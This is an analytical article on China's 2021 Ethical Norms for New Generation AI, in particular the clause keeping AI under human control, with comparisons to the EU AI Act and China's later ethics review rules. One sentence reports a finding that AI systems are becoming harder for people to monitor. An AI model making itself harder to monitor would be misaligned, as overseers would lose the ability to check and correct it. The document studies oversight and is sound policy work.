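# China's 2021 Ethical Norms for New Generation AI and human control of AI systems

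## Where the norms came from and what they say

The Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence (新一代人工智能伦理规范; "the Norms") are a Chinese government document on how people and organisations should plan, build, sell and use artificial intelligence. The National New Generation AI Governance Specialist Committee ("the Committee"), an expert body under China's Ministry of Science and Technology, issued them on 25 September 2021. They contain 25 articles, with six basic ethical requirements and 18 more specific ones, and set no penalties for violations. Much of the foreign coverage at the time focused on one clause requiring that AI always remain under human control.

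### The 2017 Plan and the 2019 Principles

The Norms are meant to implement two earlier documents named in their preamble. The older is the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released in July 2017. It is mostly an industrial strategy to make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. In the English version by Creemers, Webster and colleagues, *Full Translation* (2017), its timetable includes ethical norms "in some areas" by 2020, a first system of AI laws, ethical norms and policies by 2025, and a fuller one by 2030. The Plan also calls for an ethical code of conduct covering AI products and their design, and for the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". Official policy therefore referred to control four years before the Norms, but as a quality of AI development in general rather than something an individual user could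 exercise.

Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, describe State Council plans of this kind as aspirational "wish lists", which ministries then turn into usable instruments. The 2017 Plan placed an implementation office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology, and this office set up the Committee, according to the notice that accompanied the Committee's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019). The founding date is slightly uncertain because Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, gives February 2019, while New America's *Translation* (2019) gives March, citing the Committee's chairman, Xue Lan.

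Xue is a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing and was then dean of its Schwarzman College. New America's 2019 list of the members also names four academics, one person from the online retailer JD.com and one from the facial recognition company Megvii. Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe a somewhat different body, made up of ministry officials and experts from government-affiliated think tanks, so the membership may have changed or the 2019 list may be incomplete. Either way, the mixture is typical of Chinese policymaking on AI ethics. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (Qiao-Franco and R. Zhu, 2022) traces this policy to a fairly stable circle of people from government, universities and companies, which the government cultivates and leads.

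The Committee published its first document, the Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI ("the 2019 Principles"), on 17 June 2019. It sets out eight principles, each in a short paragraph: harmony and friendliness; fairness and justice; inclusivity and sharing; respect for privacy; security and controllability; shared responsibility; open collaboration; and agile governance, meaning rules that officials keep adjusting as the technology changes. Controllability is described as an engineering quality that developers should gradually improve, along with transparency, explainability and reliability. The document includes no right to leave an AI system or switch it off.

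A year later, Xue told the news service Yicai that more AI companies had written internal policies based on the 2019 Principles (Dou 2020, *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*). But he also said that companies should collect less user data and more strictly protect the data they already had. Xue chaired the Committee himself and had no survey to support him, so his account of the success deserves some caution, though his criticism probably deserves less.

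### Drafting and release in 2021

By the autumn of 2021, Beijing was tightening its control of large technology companies through binding rules. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law both date from that year. On 31 December, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published provisions on the algorithms that recommend content and products to users. Qiao-Franco and van Beek point out that regulations of this type provide a basis for fines and other penalties. They also write that the Cyberspace Administration favours stricter regulation, while the Ministry of Science and Technology, from which the Norms came, leans towards leniency for the sake of technical progress.

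The Norms also followed a lively academic debate. Junhua Zhu's *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (2022) reviewed 262 articles on AI ethics that Chinese journals had published up to the end of 2020. Privacy was the most discussed issue, with 99 entries in his coding, just ahead of equality (95) and threats to human agency (88). Under equality, the articles most often cited online shops that use customers' data to charge them higher prices. Another common concern was that AI would help technology companies become monopolies. All of these subjects appear in the Norms.

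The ministry's announcement, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), briefly describes research on particular topics, followed by a period of concentrated drafting and a round of consultation. According to the announcement, the drafters took account of public concern about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness. It does not name the people consulted or give the number of comments.

Xue Lan, director of the Committee, presented the finished text at the plenary session of the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. It was one of five results announced that day, along with a ranking of research cities, an index of innovation centres, a refrigerator for quantum experiments and a superconducting quantum chip (Li, 2021, *中关村论坛发布五项重大创新成果 北京连续四年蝉联全球科研城市首位*). The ministry posted the full text the next day.

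The Norms were deliberately released at a showcase for new technology. In an interview on the website of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College, Xue explained that every emerging technology meets problems, and that small ones, if ignored, pile up until the whole of society turns against the technology and its development stops. He considered the Forum the best place to spread this message. He said the Norms would give firms a clear standard and government departments a useful guide, and he compared innovation and governance to two wheels that together carry AI forward. On this account, ethical rules partly serve to protect the industry from a public backlash.

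### The text, article by article

The purpose of the Norms, stated in Article 1, is to build ethics into the whole life cycle of AI and to avoid problems such as bias, discrimination and leaks of personal information. Article 2 sets a very wide scope, which includes both a ministry that writes AI policy and a person who talks to a chatbot. The Norms apply to individuals, companies and other institutions engaged in any of four activities. "Management" means strategic planning, making and carrying out policies, regulations and technical standards, allocating resources, and supervision. "Research and development" runs from basic science to product development. "Supply" covers production, operation and sales, and "use" covers purchasing, consumption and operation.

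Article 3 contains the six basic requirements, which apply to everybody:

- **Human welfare.** The public interest takes priority. This paragraph also contains the broadest language in the document, on shared human values, human rights and harmony between people and machines.
- **Fairness and justice.** Providers of AI products and services should offer vulnerable groups an alternative where they need one.
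- **Privacy and security.** Nobody may collect or use personal information through theft, tampering, leaks or other illegal means.
- **Controllability and trustworthiness.** This is Article 3(4), the control clause, with its rights to refuse an AI service, to withdraw from an interaction and to suspend a system.
- **Accountability.** Humans are the parties ultimately responsible, and those involved should set up accountability mechanisms and not evade investigation.
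- **Ethical literacy.** People should learn about AI ethics and neither underestimate nor exaggerate the risks.

After Article 4, which only introduces the chapters that follow, come the 18 specific requirements.

| Activity | Articles and their subjects |
|---|---|
| Management | 5 agile governance; 6 setting an example; 7 correct use of power; 8 risk prevention; 9 inclusiveness and openness |
| Research and development | 10 self-discipline; 11 data quality; 12 security and transparency; 13 avoidance of bias and discrimination |
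| Supply | 14 market rules; 15 quality control; 16 users' rights and interests; 17 emergency safeguards |
| Use | 18 well-intentioned use; 19 avoidance of misuse and abuse; 20 ban on illegal and malicious use; 21 prompt feedback; 22 skill in using AI |

Under Article 7, in the management chapter, those who manage AI are to define the limits of their own authority and the procedures for exercising it, and to respect the privacy, freedom, dignity and security of the people affected. The article forbids any improper use of power that infringes the lawful rights of individuals or organisations. This is surprising because the 2019 Principles contain no comparable limit on officials and name developers, users and beneficiaries as the parties whose responsibilities need defining. However, Article 7 sets up no complaints procedure and no body to decide when a use of power is improper. The other management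 articles are milder. Article 5, for instance, warns policymakers against losing touch with reality or chasing quick results.

The Norms rely heavily on researchers to restrain themselves. Under Article 10, researchers should review their own work and avoid AI research that violates ethics. Article 13 calls for stronger ethics review when developers collect data and design algorithms, but doesn't specify who would conduct it. Article 12 repeats most of the 2019 principle on security and controllability and expands its list of qualities, so that AI systems should gradually become verifiable and predictable as well as auditable and traceable.

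The supply chapter is the most concrete. Article 14 is firmer but narrower than the 2019 Principles, which urged everyone to avoid data and platform monopolies. It forbids using such monopolies to disrupt orderly competition, but does not forbid a dominant position that does no such harm. Under Article 16, suppliers must tell users clearly when a product or service uses AI, state what it can and cannot do, and provide a simple way to choose or leave the AI mode. Under Article 17, they should have emergency mechanisms and plans for compensating losses, and be ready to help when the relevant parties lawfully intervene in a system.

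The norms also ask users to understand a product's scope and drawbacks before relying on it, and to respect the right of others not to use AI (Article 19). Article 20 bars them from using AI for illegal activities or to endanger national security, public safety or safety at work. More unusually, Article 21 asks users to report any security flaws, gaps in the law or lagging regulators they come across, and to help fix these problems.

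### Formal status

The closing chapter covers implementation in three short articles. The Committee interprets the Norms and guides their implementation (Article 23). Government departments, companies, universities and other bodies *may* write more detailed rules based on the Norms (Article 24). The Norms take effect on the day of publication and are revised as needed (Article 25).

The Norms specify neither a means of enforcement nor a punishment, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University notes at the head of its translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). Yet the Chinese terms for "must not" and "it is forbidden" recur in Articles 7, 14, 15, 16 and 20, and someone who read only those articles could easily mistake them for law. Other laws do cover some of the same conduct, since theft of personal data or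 unfair competition can be an offence regardless of the Norms. Where no other law applies, compliance is voluntary. *Algorithmic Governance for Explainability* (2023) accordingly places the Norms in a "soft governance framework", at a time when China had no legislation specifically for AI.

Databases of AI policy disagree about the status of the norms. The OECD's *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI* lists them as active and non-binding, and Digital Policy Alert's *New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Ethics Code adopted* lists them as adopted on 25 September 2021. But AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* labels them as proposed and "not yet enacted", and as applying primarily to the private sector.

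Neither AGORA label matches the text of the Norms. Article 25 put them into effect at once, and AGORA's own copy includes that article. No legislature passed the Norms, but that is true of ethical guidelines generally and does not make them a draft. The private-sector label fits the four articles on supply, but Article 2 also covers policymaking, regulation and supervision, five of the 18 specific requirements concern management, and Article 7 addresses the abuse of authority. The OECD accurately describes the Norms as active and non-binding.

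### How readers took them in 2021

The first reports in English linked the Norms to China's campaign on technology companies. In *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time*, Shen wrote in the South China Morning Post that the Norms' emphasis on user rights and risk prevention matched Beijing's goal of reining in Big Tech. The Norms' articles on monopoly and users' rights are consistent with that goal. But the Norms were a weak means of achieving it, because the power to fine came from the data laws and the internet regulator's rules.

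Shen also quoted Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at MERICS, a German research institute on China. Arcesati called the Norms the Chinese government's first specification on AI ethics, after earlier "high-level principles". She saw China choosing a "heavy-handed model", in which the state tries to manage the long-term social effects of AI, from alienation to existential risk, and she found its thinking "remarkably forward-looking". These judgements are compatible, because a state that means to steer a technology for decades has to think far ahead. But "heavy-handed" is hard to reconcile with a text that has no penalties and lets others choose whether to write detailed rules. Qiao-Franco and van Beek's phrase for China's approach to AI governance, "prudent but accommodative", fits the Norms better, although Arcesati was describing a broader model of government and may well be right about that.

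The government's own conduct drew sharper criticism. An earlier MERICS report, *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, had found genuine concern for AI ethics in China, but also state use of AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. It advised European policymakers to treat official rhetoric "with great caution". Kaushik (2021), in *AI Ethics*, a commentary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, made the same complaint more angrily, mainly citing the use of facial recognition to track Uighurs. Given that record, Article 7 is the provision most open to doubt.

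Most of Kaushik's commentary concerns the drafting. He found the text loose, hurried and full of ideals that are easy to prescribe but hard to apply. Some of his criticisms apply only to the English translation he used. He objects to a call for "inclusiveness and inclusiveness", where the Chinese has two different words, for broadly shared benefit and for inclusion. He also quotes an instruction to "rush for quick success", when the original warns against doing so. His other objections apply to the Chinese text as well. "Other related institutions" in Article 2 is undefined, a developer cannot easily test for friendliness between humans and machines, and the privacy paragraph overlaps with the new Personal Information Protection Law without explaining how the two fit together. He also expected companies to find the control clause "extremely burdensome". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's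 *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* went further and predicted severe consequences for the many popular Chinese apps that contain AI. Both forecasts assume that companies would have to comply, but the Norms themselves do not compel them to.

Later scholarship has focused more on the values than on the burden. Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, treats the Norms as soft law and finds many references to Confucian thought in them, including harmony, self-reflection and the "human–computer harmony and friendliness" that had baffled Kaushik. She explains that harmony in the Confucian tradition is a continuing effort to reconcile differences, rather than agreement, and that it demands self-discipline from those who take part. This reading makes better sense of the phrase than a literal one, and it suits a document that relies so much on self-restraint.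 It is harder to tell how far the drafters had Confucius in mind. Di Toro notes that President Hu Jintao was already promoting a "harmonious society" in 2004, and the word may have entered the Norms from ordinary political vocabulary.

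## What the human control clause requires and leaves open

The control clause, Article 3(4) of the Norms, is a single sentence. It guarantees humans full power to make their own decisions, lists the three rights to refuse, to withdraw and to suspend, and ends with a duty to ensure that AI is always under human control. The heading mentions trustworthiness as well as controllability, but the sentence deals only with control.

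### The clause phrase by phrase

The opening phrase does not specify which decisions it covers. It probably means that people keep the final say and can overrule a system when they want to, since the drafters can hardly have meant to forbid spam filters, which make thousands of decisions a day without human approval. The word for "full" in the ministry's Chinese text, 充分, fits this milder reading because it can also mean "ample".

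The three rights differ in how many people they affect. Refusing a service or withdrawing from an interaction, such as a chatbot conversation, affects only the person who does it, while suspending the system stops it for all its users. Yet the clause allows both withdrawal and suspension "at any time" (随时), and it does not reserve suspension for an operator, a company or a public authority.

The final duty is broader still, because it covers systems that nobody talks to or signs up for, such as software that balances a power grid. The word "always" allows no exceptions. However, the Chinese sentence has no grammatical subject, so it's unclear who must carry out the duty. Article 3 applies to all AI activities, so ministries, developers, sellers and users share the duty, and a user who can't find how to turn a system off has no specific party to complain to.

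This focus on people was new. The 2019 Principles treated controllability as a quality of AI systems, which a developer could improve without giving users any choice. The closest precedent for the three rights is the Principles' privacy item, which protects people's right to know and to choose and calls for a way to revoke permission to use personal data. The Norms extended this kind of choice from personal data to the AI system itself.

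The word "always" also appears in the last of the 2019 Principles, which calls for research on the risks of more advanced AI so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. The Committee's 2021 Norms call for AI to always be under human control, which is a different requirement because a system could benefit people without being under their control.

### The articles that support it

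Article 3(5) makes humans ultimately responsible, which complements the control clause because a company can't blame its algorithm for a harmful decision if people were supposed to be in control. But it doesn't specify which people are responsible, and the easiest person to blame may have very little control.

Someone with the right to suspend an AI system needs it to have the qualities in Article 12, such as auditability and predictability, to know when to suspend it. But Article 12 lets developers achieve these qualities "gradually" (逐步), while the control clause requires human control at all times. One solution would be to delay a system's release until people can audit it, but the Norms do not require this.

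Article 16 gives the rights to refuse and withdraw their most practical form by providing for a simple way to leave the "AI mode". The phrase implies that there is another mode, such as a human agent on the telephone. But Article 3(2) provides for alternatives only for vulnerable groups, and only where they need them, so anyone else who leaves the AI mode may have to give up the service.

Under Article 17, suppliers should be ready to help others intervene in AI systems. This is the closest the Norms come to a procedure for suspension, but it covers only lawful intervention, so the power to intervene has to come from outside the Norms.

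The duty in Article 19 to respect people who decline AI is relevant in the workplace. Because "use" includes purchasing, an employer that buys an AI system is a user with duties towards its staff. It is less clear whether the article protects people who are only affected by a system, such as a job applicant whose video interview the software scores, because the applicant does not "use" the software in any ordinary sense.

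### Two English translations

People who cannot read Chinese depend on translations. Two unofficial translations, one by CSET and one by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance (reproduced by AGORA), differ on important words.

| Chinese | Close rendering | CSET | AGORA's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 充分自主决策权 | full power to make one's own decisions | "fully autonomous decision-making rights" | "full power for decision-making" |
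| 中止 | suspend | "terminate" | "suspend" |
| 始终处于人类控制之下 | always under human control | "always under human control" | "always under meaningful human control" |

Both "rights" and "power" are reasonable translations in the top row, because 权 can stand for either. A right is a claim that others must respect, while a power is something a person can actually exercise.

"Terminate" is harder to defend as a translation of 中止. Chinese law uses 中止 for pausing a lawsuit or the performance of a contract, which may later resume, and 终止 for ending it. A right to suspend is weaker than a right to terminate, which would let someone shut a system down for good. The clause doesn't say who may restart a suspended system or when, so a company could respect a user's suspension and resume operation a minute later.

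The added word "meaningful" changes the most. "Meaningful human control" is a term from the debate on autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. In the account of Liu and Xu, two researchers at Chinese universities, people must have authority to operate the system, understand how it reaches decisions, be able to correct it effectively, and answer for the result. A manager who approves every recommendation without reading it is formally in control and might satisfy the Chinese clause, but does not have meaningful control in this sense.

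Someone who has read only AGORA's copy of the Norms could therefore overestimate the standard they set. Even with the extra word, though, the Norms would not have settled what companies must do. Liu and Xu themselves write that the term has no universally accepted definition and is too unclear to serve directly as law.

### A delivery algorithm as a test case

What the clause requires depends largely on who its "humans" are. The Chinese word, 人类, means humankind, whereas Article 16 refers specifically to users (用户). In food delivery, for example, a platform's dispatch algorithm assigns each order to a courier and sets a deadline, and related rules determine pay and penalties. The human in control could be the customer, the courier, an engineer at the platform or the city regulator.

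Customers can easily exercise two of the three rights, by declining to order or by closing the app and telephoning the restaurant. But they cannot ask for a human dispatcher instead, and it would be strange if the third right let one customer suspend the system for everyone.

Couriers can log off whenever they like, but they lose income when they do. Refusing a single order can also cost them money. Caijing's *困在算法里的8400万劳动者，将迎来权益保障新规* (2026) describes a courier in Henan province who arrived at a shop that was open but not accepting delivery orders. He cancelled the order, and the platform fined him 50 yuan. It rejected his appeal because his evidence did not show the shop's details.

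Couriers cannot suspend a delivery platform's algorithm, even when its scoring system temporarily stops them from taking orders. Zhao (2026), in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商*, reports that Meituan, a large delivery company, has replaced fines for lateness with a points scheme modelled on driving licences. Couriers who lose too many points for lateness must take a training course or stop accepting orders for a while.

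The engineer has the technical means to suspend dispatch but acts on the company's instructions. An engineer who halted a city's deliveries out of concern for the couriers could cite the control clause but would probably still lose their job. The regulator has no service to refuse, no interaction to leave, and no technical means to suspend dispatch. It could order a suspension if another law gave it the power, and under Article 17 the platform should cooperate.

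The most sensible reading is that each individual may refuse and withdraw, while only those responsible for the system may suspend it, though the text does not make this distinction. If every individual held all three rights, one courier could stop a city's deliveries. But if the rights belonged only to humankind as a whole, a platform could claim that its managers were exercising them on everyone's behalf, and the clause would give individual couriers no control.

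In practice, Chinese couriers have collectively gained some influence over algorithms. In March 2026, the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, the official union body, joined the labour ministry and two business federations in issuing trial guidelines for negotiating with platforms over labour rules and algorithms. By 10 November, 18 major platforms in delivery, ride-hailing, express parcels and road freight had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers, according to Xinhua's *超2500万人受益！平台劳动规则变了* (2026). The courier company SF promised 30 days' notice of major changes that affect income, and the ride-hailing company T3 promised to answer drivers' appeals within 72 hours.

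It is hard to know how much of this the negotiations achieved. According to Zhao's own chronology, Meituan began replacing fines for some couriers in 2022 and announced in August 2025 that it would abolish them altogether, months before the guidelines appeared. The agreements are also promises, and the union federation is still working on a system to monitor them. As described in the published accounts, they do not mention the Norms. Still, they cover the algorithm's rules, which no courier could change by logging off.

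Draft rules that the labour ministry published on 8 October 2026 would give individual workers more protection. Southern Metropolis Daily's *外卖员、主播等权益新规* (2026) sets out the main provisions. A person would have to check the facts and grounds before a platform stopped sending a courier orders, banned an account or demanded substantial compensation. A person would also have to reply within 48 hours if a worker disputed a ban, a performance assessment or their pay. Platforms would also have to explain the basic workings of algorithms that affect workers' rights. The ministry took comments until 8 November. Unlike the Norms, the rules will bind platforms if the ministry adopts them.

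Article 3(1) of the Norms gives priority to the public interest, while Article 3(4) lets humans suspend a system at any time. If couriers wanted to halt a dispatch system that was delivering medicine during a flood, the two provisions would conflict, and the Norms have no procedure for choosing between them. The draft rules settle a related conflict in favour of speed. In a major emergency involving public safety or the public interest, the algorithm may penalise a worker without prior human review, provided that a person checks the decision promptly afterwards. This is a reasonable compromise, but it means that an appeal to the public interest can weaken human control as well as strengthen it.

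Stopping a system can be dangerous. When a food delivery dispatch system fails at dinner time, meals usually just arrive cold, but a self-driving car that halts in the fast lane or a surgical robot that freezes during an operation could kill someone. The clause makes the right to suspend unconditional, and the Norms do not require a system to reach a safe condition before it stops. Article 17 calls for emergency mechanisms but does not describe them.

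The clause also sets no standard for how quickly or how well people must be able to intervene. A 48-hour wait may be acceptable in a dispute about pay, but it is a long time for a courier with a banned account and rent to pay, and too late to change an order due in half an hour.

### What adequate control would take

*Meaningful human control* (2021), by Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, offers a more demanding standard. It starts from two conditions proposed by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. "Tracking" requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people concerned, as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature. "Tracing" requires at least one person who designs or works with the system to have a proper technical and moral understanding of it. The Delft group turned these conditions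 into four properties that engineers could aim for.

One is an explicit boundary on the situations in which the system may operate, based on what it ought to do as well as what it can do. For example, the designers of a dispatch algorithm would have to decide in advance whether it should send couriers out in a typhoon. Under Article 16 of the Norms, suppliers should state limits, but these need not include moral ones.

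Another property is that people and the system should have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. A dispatch algorithm can fail here if it has no data on a bridge closure that the courier knows about, because it may then count a delivery as late when the courier would not. Scholars quoted by Southern Metropolis Daily want platforms to account for closed roads, cancelled ferries and the distance a courier must actually travel.

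The property most relevant to the control clause concerns the balance between ability, authority and responsibility, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from earlier work on human-machine systems. In short:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should be held responsible for something they have no authority over, or be given authority they can't exercise. Final authority alone is therefore not enough. For example, the driver of a highly automated car may be entitled to take the wheel at any moment, but may not be able to do so safely after an hour of inattention.

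By this measure, the Norms are unbalanced. The control clause gives people authority and Article 3(5) gives them responsibility, but their ability depends on developers' gradual progress under Article 12 and on users' efforts to learn the necessary skills under Article 22. A courier fined because a kitchen was slow has responsibility without authority or ability. One of Meituan's changes reduces this mismatch. According to China National Radio's *商家出餐晚了 配送超时由谁担责？* (2026), the system can now automatically extend the deadline in more than 30 abnormal situations, including slow kitchens and customers who do not answer.

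The remaining property is an inspectable link between what the system does and the human decisions behind it. Investigators should be able to trace a harmful outcome to the people whose choices led to it, and those people should have known at the time that they were responsible. On paper, the Norms satisfy this fairly well, since they call for both traceability and accountability mechanisms.

The Delft group developed these four proposed properties through discussion and illustrated them with two imagined cases, automated driving and hiring. This does not prove that a system with all four would be under control, but the properties do show what a bare right to suspend leaves out.

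The EU's AI Act has legal requirements that address several of the same gaps. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or disregard that output, and stop the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The article also covers automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the context.

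Article 14 is therefore much more precise than the control clause about how people should intervene, but narrower about who may do so. The control clause offers broader powers, with weaker means of securing them. Article 14 gives powers only to the people assigned to oversee a system, and only if the Act classes that system as high-risk. A dispatch algorithm would probably qualify, since the high-risk list includes AI used in employment, but a courier in Paris would still have no right under Article 14 to press the stop button.

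The legal difference is smaller for now, because Article 14 does not yet compel companies to provide human oversight either. The high-risk rules, including Article 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the high-risk list, including those used in employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation.

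### Individual autonomy and collective welfare

Comparisons of Chinese and Western AI ethics often contrast collective welfare with individual freedom. In *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, Du (2025) begins with this contrast as part of the problem to investigate, distinguishing liberal democracies from "state-driven models like China" by how they rank individual liberties and the good of society. The dissertation also calls China's approach state-centric, partly because binding legislation makes up 37.9% of the references to regulatory approaches in its Chinese documents. That figure reflects the kind of regulation a government prefers, but it is little evidence of whose interests the regulation protects.

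The Norms partly support a collective reading, but a purely collective ethic would not easily explain their protections for individuals. Article 3(1) puts the public interest first, the subject of the control clause is humankind, and an individual whose rights a company ignores has no remedy under the Norms. But only individuals can refuse a service or leave an interaction, and neither right depends on whether using it benefits society. Article 19 also protects people who don't want to use AI. These provisions fit the Chinese debate that preceded the Norms, since threats to human agency were among the most common subjects in the articles Zhu reviewed.

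The contrast is even weaker in practice. The EU's Article 14 aims to protect fundamental rights, but it relies on trained overseers and gives affected individuals no way to stop the system themselves. In China, an official union negotiated over algorithms on behalf of millions of workers, and some of the results, such as a deadline for answering a driver's appeal, benefit individuals. Article 3(1) of the Norms suggests that the public interest would prevail in a direct conflict, so the usual claim about Chinese AI ethics is probably right on that point, though it is wrong if it means that individual autonomy has no independent place in the Norms.

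Human control, whether individual or collective, requires that people can tell what a system is doing. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that allow such monitoring are weakening.

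## How ethics review turned controllability into a test for AI projects

Even where people can see what an AI system is doing, the Norms give nobody the job of checking it, and a company that ignores the Norms faces no penalty. Sheehan (2022) raised this problem a few months after their release in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary that compared three branches of the Chinese government. The Cyberspace Administration was writing binding rules for recommendation algorithms, and a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology was developing tests and certificates for "trustworthy AI". The Ministry of Science and Technology had the "lightest" approach, relying on companies and researchers to supervise themselves. Sheehan thought this was out of step with Beijing's increasingly hands-on technology policy, and that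 the mismatch could undermine the ministry's efforts.

The weakness mattered particularly for human control. In a later interview with Colville of the China Media Project, Sheehan recalled that before ChatGPT only the science ministry had mentioned AI safety issues, including loss of human control. The Cyberspace Administration, which could punish companies, focused mainly on public opinion.

One reply to the criticism that the Norms lack force is that later instruments supplied it. Since 2022, Chinese authorities have built an ethics review system in which committees can refuse AI projects and must now examine their controllability, among other things. How far this answers the criticism depends on what the committees can demand and whether the system derives in any part from the Norms.

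### From advice to committees

The science ministry was working on ethics review before the Norms appeared. In July 2021 it published a draft calling on universities, laboratories and companies to set up internal review committees. The final version came out in March 2022 ("the 2022 Opinions") and is translated in CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). The general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued it, so it carried much more political weight than the work of an expert committee.

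The 2022 Opinions cover all of science but single out AI, medicine and the life sciences as fields that need review committees. They require a list of high-risk research to be drawn up and describe sanctions under which authorities may stop a project, recover its funding or temporarily bar the people responsible from state-funded research. Because the Opinions are a policy document, officials still needed a legal basis for punishing anyone. The Opinions call for important ethics norms to be turned into law "in a timely fashion". They also call for ethics norms for AI, without mentioning the ones the Committee had issued six months earlier.

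Ten state bodies, including the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission, turned this policy into a procedure in September 2023 by issuing trial measures for ethics review. According to China's Ministry of Science and Technology, the Central Science and Technology Commission approved the text. Under the measures, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), an ethics review committee needs at least seven members, some of them from outside the organisation, and two-thirds of those present must support a decision. For AI, the committee must check that algorithms, models and systems follow a list of principles that includes controllability, a term the measures don't define.

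### The 2026 procedure

The 2026 Review Measures adapted this general procedure to AI. By then the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had taken the lead. Sheehan explains in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that a 2023 reorganisation shifted the science ministry towards strategic planning, while the industry ministry leads on industrial applications of AI. The measures are dated 20 March, and ten departments published them in early April, as Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported.

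The 2026 measures apply to AI research and development that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. Article 9 of the official text, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), refers back to the 2023 measures, which require organisations to set up an ethics committee if their AI research touches ethically sensitive areas. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a commentary with an English translation, describes this duty more broadly and says that it covers every university, research institution and company developing AI. An organisation without a committee can send its project to an outside "service centre", which local authorities or ministries may establish.

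The project leader submits a plan, a risk assessment and a signed commitment to research ethics. The plan must cover how the algorithm works, where the data come from, how the team will test the system and who is likely to use it. The risk assessment must include arrangements for monitoring and emergencies.

If the risks are no greater than those of everyday life, two committee members can review the project under a simplified procedure. Otherwise, at least five members meet, with expertise in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. They concentrate on six subjects:

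| Subject | What the committee asks |
|---|---|
| Human welfare | Does the project have scientific and social value, and do its benefits justify its risks? |
| Fairness | Are the training data and design reasonable, and do they guard against bias and the exploitation of workers by algorithms? |
| Controllability and trustworthiness | Is the system robust, can users intervene, and are there monitoring and emergency plans? |
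| Transparency | Does the developer reasonably disclose the system's purpose, logic and risks, and work to make it explainable? |
| Traceable responsibility | Do logs record what happens at each stage, and are the staff qualified? |
| Privacy | Are the protections for private data sufficient? |

Within 30 days of accepting the application, the committee approves the project, sends it back for revision and another review, or refuses it. Geopolitechs' translation calls the second outcome "approval after modification", which makes it sound easier than it is. The committee can extend the deadline in complicated cases. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal, but the appeal goes to the same committee. The committee reviews approved projects again, generally at least every 12 months, and may suspend or end them.

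Three kinds of project also need expert re-examination:

- human–machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

The 2023 measures already included all three on their high-risk list, alongside four kinds of biological and brain research. These projects generally undergo follow-up reviews at least every six months.

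Article 26 allows a project to skip expert re-examination if it already falls under another system of registration, filing or approval that includes ethical requirements. The article gives synthetic media, recommendation algorithms and generative AI services as examples. *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), the industry ministry's official explanation of the measures, presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The exemption avoids duplication, but it could cover many systems that influence public opinion, since recommendation algorithms and generative AI are obvious tools for doing so. Human control of these systems would then depend on how seriously the other regulator treats ethics.

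The measures set no fines of their own. Article 32 leaves penalties to the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, along with other relevant rules. Data law already covers a developer who misuses patient records, but the penalty is less clear for one who skips the review and leaks no data. The 2023 measures, which fill gaps in the 2026 text, list unapproved research as a violation but also leave the punishment to other laws. The law on scientific progress is the most obvious one to apply, but Xia, Wang and Ge (2026) write in *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设*, a survey of Chinese research organisations, that its ethical requirements lack detailed implementing rules and are hard to apply.

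Geopolitechs compares the resulting system to the regulation of medicines and also mentions the ethics review of medical research, which is a closer match. A drug company needs a regulator's permission to sell a medicine, whereas an AI developer's own committee usually decides whether its project may proceed. Even so, this is stricter than the Norms, which did not require developers to seek anyone's permission.

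### Controllability and the three rights

Article 15(3) has the same heading as the control clause, "controllability and trustworthiness" (可控可信). The committee must consider whether the system is robust enough for open environments, extreme situations and interference. It must also consider "whether users are able to control, guide, and intervene in the basic operation" of the system (Geopolitechs' translation), and whether the developer has plans for continuous monitoring and emergencies.

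The ethics review leaves out two of the three rights in the Norms, so a system could pass without letting anyone refuse the service or withdraw from an interaction. The third, the right to suspend, is covered only indirectly, since "intervene" could mean stopping a system or merely adjusting it. The committee can suspend a developer's project, but this doesn't give the public a way to stop a system already in use.

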